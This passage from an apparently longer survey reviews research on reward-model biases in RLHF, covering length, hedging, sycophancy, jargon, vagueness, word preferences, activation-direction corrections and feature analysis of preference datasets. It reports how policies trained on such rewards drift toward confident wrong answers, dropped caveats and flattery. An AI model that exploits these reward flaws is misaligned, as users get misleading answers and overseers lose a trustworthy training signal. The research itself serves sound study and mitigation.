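Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics, where a solution can grow much longer and stay correct. They had a Llama model solve each problem 100 times and took one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. By their standard, a reward model could score the short and long versions differently, but length should not make it prefer a wrong answer. It should therefore choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one was short or long.

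They tested five reward models. One, from 2023, builds on the older language model DeBERTa. The other four are recent, and most are near the top of a public ranking. Three of these are from the Skywork family and one is from the research institute AllenAI. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
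|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It picked the long correct solutions because they were long. The four newer models instead penalised length. Lengthening the correct solution made AllenAI's model switch to a short wrong answer on at least a quarter of the problems. Fein and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some of the penalty may have been justified, since a small model's rewrites can introduce mistakes as well as padding.

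The same reward models look quite different on ordinary data. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, all five tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. An auditor who looked only at these correlations would conclude that AllenAI's model, at 0.37, favoured length too much, and correcting for that might make its real fault worse.

### Expressions of doubt and familiar styles

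Fein and colleagues applied the same approach to hedging, using four sets of questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". In their view, a reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. The models also favored the plain answer when both answers were wrong. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one less than 1% of the time, so a policy trained on such a reward would learn to state wrong answers confidently.

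They also tested whether the reward models prefer the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they compared the probability one model assigned to the text with the median of nine others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by familiar phrasing, which could come from the many machine-written answers in preference data. Unlike the mathematics test, this analysis does not hold quality fixed. Text that is likely under a capable model may be better text, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as a correlation with length.

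### Removing a direction from the activations

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's activations and leave its weights alone. They begin with pairs that differ in the unwanted feature, such as the long and short versions of the correct solutions. For each answer they record h, the list of numbers in the last layer at the end of the text, from which the model calculates the reward. They average h over the long answers and over the short ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. This gives a difference-of-means probe, p, a direction that points from "short" to "long". Whenever the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

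h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h is the probe's reading of the answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the probe's reading of the new activations is exactly zero. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first make the probes perpendicular to each other and then subtract the component along each one.

The effect on the score is easy to work out if the final step is linear, so that reward = w · h + b. Substituting h_new gives

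new reward = old reward − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

The term w · p measures how much the reward depends on the direction. Suppose it is −0.4 and the readings are 5 for a long answer and 2 for a short one. The direction then contributes −2.0 points to the long answer and −0.8 to the short one, which is a 1.2-point penalty for length. Removing the direction's contribution removes this penalty. If the reward favours length, w · p is positive and the same formula subtracts points from long answers. The method therefore corrects a bias for or against length without anyone specifying the sign.

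After the correction, AllenAI's model preferred the long correct solutions 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Their accuracy on short solutions hardly changed. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2 points. DeBERTa fell to about 46% on both long and short solutions, since removing its length bias could not give it mathematical ability. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

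The correction also raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI's model on RewardBench 2. This correlation is the usual measure of length bias, so the bias appeared to grow even though the model made fewer mistakes caused by length.

### Which biases yield

The method also worked well on hedging, where the average accuracy penalty shrank from 22.6 points to almost nothing. It worked less consistently on position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions varied with the position of the correct option, and the correction reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to 4. The correction made no difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

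Sycophancy was hard to separate from quality. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the answer that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced this in many cases but also made the models less likely to accept good suggestions. On one set of varied tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%. But on questions it had got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%.

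To see why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each bias in the activations, removed the direction it had used and trained another. A score of 1 means the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
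| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

For length and uncertainty, one direction holds most of the information a linear classifier can find, so removing it removes most of the bias. The sycophancy classifier had to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, and it did so poorly. The activations seem to represent both as agreement, so no single direction contains only the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues also place model style in the resistant group, arguing that it is entangled with content and varies between prompts. The classifier scores for style give this only modest support, because they resemble those for position.

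Even a bias that can be removed may share its direction with something useful. In another test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each model's preferred level correlated with correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best calibrated model. Removing them at half strength did not lower Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation.

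### When a correction goes too far

The simplest way to correct for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount of reward per word. But reward may not rise linearly with length, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit the curve. For reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, *CoLD* (2025) combines a length penalty with a learned estimate of the reward due to wordy phrasing. However, fitting the curve more accurately doesn't show how much of it is bias. If longer answers also contain more useful detail, the curve includes the reward for that detail.

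The data used to fit the curve also matters. A method by Huang and colleagues fits one curve to answers from many prompts. In Fein and colleagues' tests, it cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the method could make results worse. On mathematics problems with 64 candidate solutions each, it raised the correlation for AllenAI's reward model from 0.03 to 0.15, and the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

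Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a length penalty in actual training. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each value of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

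Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that training shifts from optimizing the corrected feature to optimizing another that correlates with reward. Reward models already score caveats low, and caveats also make answers longer, so a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping them. This explains the confidence better than the lost accuracy, which may also have come from the policy having fewer words to work out an answer.

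Lamparth and colleagues distinguish substitution from overcorrection, in which the true quality of answers falls and no other unwanted feature changes. A developer can overcorrect by making the penalty too strong or by penalizing a feature that carries real value. To tell which happened, they suggest repeating the correction at several partial strengths. If some weaker version improves on the original reward, the penalty was too strong, and if none does, the developer penalized the wrong feature. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can separate a successful correction from these failures, because the outcome depends on what the policy later writes. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to certify success.

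### Quality without an answer key

The partial-strength test requires a measure of true quality, and so does calling a preference a "bias". Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Preference data alone cannot establish this. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which other features are listed. For example, length may add nothing and count as spurious if the list includes the number of relevant facts in an answer, but it counts as relevant if that number is left out, because length is then a proxy for it.

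Mathematics provides the missing measure of quality because anyone can check the final number. Fein and colleagues can therefore say that a wrong solution should not outscore a right one just for being short, but that check doesn't show whether a student is better served by 171 words or 477.

For open-ended advice, nobody can lengthen an answer and be sure its quality has stayed the same. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city. A longer reply might discuss housing costs, their partner's career and whether they could move back later. Each addition makes the reply longer, but it may be what the person needed or something they had already considered.

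Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their method to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. They had no verified solutions to rewrite, so they built the probe by comparing the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each request. Those answers probably differed in thoroughness as well as length, so a probe built from them will remove some of both. For four of the reward models, a language-model judge that adjusts for length preferred the answers chosen with the correction 51% to 54% of the time. For AllenAI's model, it preferred them only 46% of the time. These results don't show whether the correction removed something valuable or the judge's own adjustment was off.

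### Deferring to raters' taste

One view is that the raters should decide. If people who see both answers prefer the longer one, then it is better for the purpose, and a reward that favours it is working as intended. Advice and conversation have no other obvious standard. A developer who subtracts points for length is still relying on taste, because the size of the penalty reflects the developer's own preferences. Raters also respond to more than surface features. In Hu and colleagues' example, they rejected the 600-word verdict on a tweet. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people who compared several answers trusted those with an explanation more, but trusted them less when the explanation was false.

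Raters may prefer longer answers even when they are no better, because raters can't always judge quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A rater influenced this way prefers the longer answer partly because they wrongly believe it is more likely to be correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate, which leaves them more dependent on appearances when expert advice matters most. Raters also judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so their choices cannot reflect its results.

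The second argument is stronger when an answer depends on facts, because raters want correct answers and would presumably withdraw a preference based on a mistake. It is weaker for a bedtime story or a letter of condolence, where the main purpose is the effect on the reader.

Even if researchers defer to raters' taste, a reward model can still favor length too much. If raters choose the longer of two versions 60% of the time, their taste accounts for a gap of only 0.4 points, as in the earlier bulleted list example. A reward model with a gap of 2 points has a fault by the raters' own standard, and researchers can find it using only human choices on the same pairs, without an independent measure of quality. The WebGPT reward model probably had such a fault, since it relied on length far more heavily than the people whose choices trained it. To learn whether the longer version deserves the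 remaining 0.4 points, researchers could give the raters time and sources to check both versions, and see whether they still prefer the longer one.

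## Flattery, vagueness and jargon: testing with matched answers

Testing a reward model with matched pairs requires its scores, but not its training data or activations. If people judge the same pairs, the tester can see whether the model favours a feature more than they do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five features common in chatbots' answers.

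### How the researchers made the pairs

The five features are length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). In one example, the plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version uses terms such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. Each sycophancy question contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, which call for specific answers.

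GPT-4o wrote the answers and then rewrote them. A language model told to add jargon may also correct a mistake or smooth out a clumsy sentence, and a tester who compared the rewrite with the original would attribute the effect of those improvements to the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used a method from *RATE* (2024). The rewriter adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it, and the tester compares the two rewrites. If the rewriter polishes every text equally, the polish adds the same number of points to both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them.

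The results consist of two rates. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of three people prefer different versions:

skew = (1/N) × Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |m − h|

Here N is the number of pairs, m is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and h records the human majority's choice in the same way. Miscalibration should be as low as possible, and the skew should match people's rate. Neither measure includes the size of the gap between the two scores, which affects how fast training amplifies a feature.

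### Where the models and people disagreed

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. On average, the models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

The models' preference for structure is the strongest of these but the least worrying, because people preferred the structured version about as often, and models and people conflicted on only 12.6% of those pairs. The preference for length is more clearly a fault, because people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. The models also preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half of them.

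Jargon is a different kind of failure, because the models showed almost no preference about it while people disliked it. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The two conflicted on more than 50% of pairs, and would have conflicted on about 49% if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's. Training on such a reward would probably not make jargon more common, since best-of-two selection increases a feature only if it wins more than half of the comparisons. It would also do little to remove jargon that the policy had picked up elsewhere.

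For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often. Three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who use such judges to label preference pairs may therefore introduce a bias that human raters would not have.

Some of the measured conflict is due to noise in the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how well the three raters agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The average for length was 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two versions would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. If 60% of the population prefers one version, a majority of three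 raters will pick the other 35% of the time, and a reward model that had learned the population's preference perfectly would be counted as wrong in those cases.

The verdicts on vagueness were much more consistent, with about 57% unanimous. But the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They had chosen to study vagueness as a flaw and could probably recognise the vague version.

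### From the training data to the scores

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to a bonus of about 0.6 points for structure and 0.2 for jargon.

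People preferred the answer with jargon in slightly more than half of the comparisons in the training data, but in only about a fifth of the matched pairs. This is probably because ordinary answers that use technical terms often also show expert knowledge, and the people labeling the training data favored the combination. Different people judged the two sets, which may also explain part of the difference.

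The other three features are harder to trace to the training data. Their correlation with the training labels was about the same as with people's verdicts on the matched pairs, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models favor vague answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a reward model from scratch on balanced data, so the link between data and scores remains a correlation.

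They retrained the existing models on counterfactual pairs. For each feature, they took 500 to 1,000 comparisons in which neither answer showed it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The table gives the changes after retraining in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
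| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement in miscalibration is clearly different from zero only for vagueness and jargon. The models already matched people's preference for structure, so pairs in which the structured answer always loses could only push them below it. The reward models for length in the previous section overshot similarly. A developer may want a reward model to favor sycophancy less than people do, so a rise in miscalibration for sycophancy is not necessarily a failure.

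GPT-4o produced both the training pairs and the test pairs using the same rewriting instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the way GPT-4o writes jargon or vague prose. Testing on human-written answers would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### What else a rewrite changes

The instruction for the length pairs was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is hardly possible. In the researchers' example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds information and jargon as well as words. In another example, the vague answer uses a series of labelled headings while the specific one is in ordinary prose. The models favored structure so strongly that layout may account for part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

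The second rewrite does not solve this problem, because it cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes to every text. It does not cancel the side effects of changing the feature. For example, if the rewriter adds facts when it lengthens a text and removes them when it shortens one, the final two versions still differ in their facts.

The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, but if the researchers used the instruction as printed, the pairs behind the 89.5% figure did not isolate structure.

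Even perfect rewrites would leave the tester with the problem of choosing what to test, and few testers would have thought of goblins.

### Training a model to propose the features

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest which features a reward model scores highly. Their explainer reads a prompt and two scored answers, and describes what the higher-scoring answer does more than the other. One description was "Restates the original equation before solving it."

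The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several candidate explanations for each pair of answers, and another language model tests them by editing both answers. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Explanations that pass both tests become the chosen examples for a round of DPO, and those that fail become the rejected ones.

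He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If edits moved each score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. When a language model judged which answer fitted a description better, it picked the higher-scoring one 82% to 92% of the time. Most descriptions were therefore true of the higher-scoring answer, but more than half failed to identify a behaviour that reliably changed the score.

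Passing both tests is not conclusive either, because these edits can change more than one thing. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scoring answer, at 0.3 points, was muddled enough to suggest that cattle have wings. The explainer said that the better answer responds directly before giving context. To add this behaviour to the weaker answer, the editor put a sentence at the front saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose to 3.0, but the new sentence had also corrected the answer. To remove the behaviour from the better answer, the editor moved the same statement later, and the score fell only from 7.1 to 5.8. This smaller change is probably closer to the effect of directness alone on the score.

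To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by a reward model built on Mistral 7B. GPT-5.5 helped them select and group behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality. They arrived at six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's context, coverage of neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

The last suspected feature is debatable, because a stated range may be honest and useful. Fein and colleagues consider it a fault that reward models score hedged answers too low, and retraining against statements of uncertainty could make it worse. Fifty pairs are also too few to reliably reveal a rare habit. A word that appears in one answer in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing in those 100 answers.

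He and colleagues then added the suspected biases to rejected answers and retrained three reward models on the resulting pairs. They also retrained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a control that Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists answers that exploit its weaknesses.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
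|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so without this control the targeted pairs would have looked more than twice as effective as they were. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for 5.3 of the 7.8 points FsfairX gained and 4.4 of the 5.5 points the Mistral model gained.

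### Searching a dataset or a whole vocabulary

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data for features that a model could exploit. A language model proposes patterns as short lines of code, such as a check for more than 300 words, and a program runs each check on every answer. *UNMASK* keeps a pattern if it is significantly more common among either chosen or rejected answers, after correcting for the number of patterns tested, and if the association reappears in held-out data.

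They applied this search to RewardBench 2, the general test set that Fein and colleagues also used. The table shows an example from each subset. An odds ratio of 2 means that an answer with the pattern has twice the odds of being in the group shown as an answer without it.

| Subset | Pattern | Group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
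| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise_IF | No significant pattern among 95 | – | – |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the search recovers known biases of reward models. It finds familiar features such as length and formatting, but their direction sometimes differs from the known bias. Reward models usually favour long answers, whereas in Focus and Ties the long answers were more often the rejected ones, so a reward model with the usual bias would lose points there. Some patterns are also not faults. For example, an apology often introduces a refusal, which is the right response to a dangerous request.

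The researchers tested no reward model on these patterns, so their results show only what a model could learn from such data. In their experiments on text classifiers, the classifiers did not always rely on patterns that predicted the label. The researchers found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. One classifier relied on nine of them and another on six. Neither measurably relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, although that test used only 27 examples and could have missed an effect. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predicted the label well, but editing them out did not measurably change the classifier's verdict.

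The empty result for Precise_IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, has two possible explanations. There may be no simple pattern to find. If one prompt asks for at most 50 words and another for at least 500, a preference for long answers will not help with both. Or, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, there may be a pattern that their code cannot express, since a line of code can count headings but cannot reliably recognise vagueness or flattery.

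An exhaustive search does not depend on anyone's suggestions. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each model based on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

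Christian and colleagues found that one reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". It gave its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes, but also to "pathologist" and "blacks". The reward models they tested systematically undervalued references to groups such as Jews, Black people and homosexuals, which they suggest may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. The models also overvalued common words. Their rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, so an audit of one reward model is a poor guide to another.

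A complete search is practical only for very short answers, since a Llama 3 model has more than 16 billion possible two-token answers. A high score for "goblin" as the greatest thing ever would also reveal little about how the reward model would score the word in a metaphor about software. But a tester could take a fixed sentence, such as "There is a little ___ in the loop", and score every word in the gap. This would compare "goblin" with every other word even if no one had noticed "goblin" yet, though the tester would still have to think of a suitable sentence.

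### Rewards implied by a model's own probabilities

DPO leaves no separate reward model to test, but the trained policy still implies a reward for every answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared such implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. An explicit model calculates the reward from h, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and the whole answer inside the network. An implicit one uses the DPO formula given earlier, which compares the answer's probability before and after training. Even when both kinds start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, the implicit kind is often less accurate on new comparisons.

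One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose correct answers are round trips that visit every point of a network once. The implicit reward models distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single valid route.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the difference to what happens in one training step. They assume for simplicity that the internal representations stay fixed. In an explicit reward model, a step on one preference pair then changes the reward of any new answer in proportion to

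h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The new answer gains reward if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains reward too.

In an implicit reward model, the change depends on individual tokens. It is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new answer and one in a training answer. For the chosen answer, each term is the similarity of the two preceding contexts multiplied by a coefficient. If the new answer has token a and the chosen answer has token b, the coefficient is

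ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's context) − P(b in a's context) + S

where S is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. The rejected answer contributes similar terms with the opposite sign.

Suppose the chosen answer contains "goblin" at a point where the model gives "goblin" and "gremlin" a probability of 30% each and spreads the rest thinly over other words. S is then about 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. For a new answer with the same context, the coefficient is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.58 if the next word is "goblin" and −0.42 if it is "gremlin". Training raises the reward for "goblin" and lowers it for "gremlin", a close substitute, because a higher probability for one leaves less for the other.

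A small experiment by Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this effect. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

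The contrast was smaller with ordinary chat data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated chat comparisons | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so sensitivity to particular tokens cannot be the only difference between the two kinds of reward model. Razin and colleagues do not establish why they did better.

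The theory predicts that the kind of reward affects how far a preference for a word spreads. If "goblin" is more common in the chosen answers, DPO should teach the model to favour that word and may make "gremlin" rarer. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs could learn to favour mischievous creatures in general, including ones that never appeared in the data. In ChatGPT, mentions of gremlins rose along with mentions of goblins, and OpenAI later identified trolls and ogres as tics too. This fits a reward that responds to meaning, but the model could also have picked up several words at once by imitating earlier answers.

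A reward model can favour a single word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared answers with and without the word "AI". The version with the word won 76.9% of the time under an explicit reward model and 74.4% under a DPO model's implicit reward, but reward models from other developers more often preferred the version without it. To learn how widely such a preference extends, a tester also has to try close substitutes for the word.

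## Seven human feedback datasets and the inside of reward models

A preference dataset records which answers people chose but not why. Movva and colleagues used an SAE to suggest reasons for the choices in seven public datasets, without starting from a list of candidates. Other researchers have looked for features in the scores and activations of reward models.

### From answer pairs to named features

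The SAE reduces the difference between two answers' embeddings to 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature. For example, a positive value for "uses emojis" means that answer A uses more emojis than answer B.

A language model writes five descriptions of each feature, each based on different example pairs. A second language model then reads other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed, depending on the dataset.

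For each remaining feature, a regression estimates how well it predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because length has its own coefficient, a feature's estimated effect should not include the effect of longer answers. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the predicted probability that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the probability that A wins when B has more of it.

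A language model could describe more of the SAE's features than of those produced by simpler ways of dividing up the same differences. In one comparison, an average of 19.6 of the SAE's 32 features had descriptions with significant fidelity, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

Descriptions can have significant fidelity without matching their features closely, however. The SAE's average correlation was 0.33, and similar descriptions can belong to features with opposite effects. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" was associated with a win rate 29 percentage points higher, while one described as "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" was associated with a win rate 10 points lower.

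### What a dataset can measure

The SAE's input doesn't include the raters' choices, so its features show only what a dataset can measure. For two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all with a subject such as abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, so they differ in content, such as budget or luxury travel. A reward model can learn a good deal about refusals from PRISM, but none of Community Alignment's named features concerns them. Developers can find such a gap before they pay any raters, because this step needs only the answers.

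### What the raters preferred

The table gives some of the effects the regression found, in percentage points, and the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
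| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives no opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Because the answers are in random order, a change of +19 percentage points means that when two answers are equally long, the one with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time and loses 40.5%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. A refusal wins about 34.5% of the time (a gap of −0.6), and prose in Community Alignment wins about 26% of the time (a gap of −1.0).

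To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. Flippant jokes were associated with a higher win rate on Reddit and LMArena and a lower one in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance, which Community Alignment's raters disliked. LMArena's users preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any of the other 11 features.

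The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their raters, so conflicting preferences may not mean that people disagree about the same answers. For example, a joke can suit a Reddit thread but not a reply to someone who needs help. Developers often mix several datasets to train one reward model. If the model can use the prompts to tell the datasets apart, it may learn each preference in its own context. Otherwise, conflicting preferences partly cancel out, and the result depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

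Raters within one dataset also disagree. Prose was the least popular feature in Community Alignment, yet an estimated 18% of its raters prefer prose to lists. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone will be wrong for these raters, even if it fits the average perfectly. Adjusting this one preference for each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their choices.

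### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture by comparing the features with a reward model that they trained on the same data. They used the AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's.

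| Dataset | SAE features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

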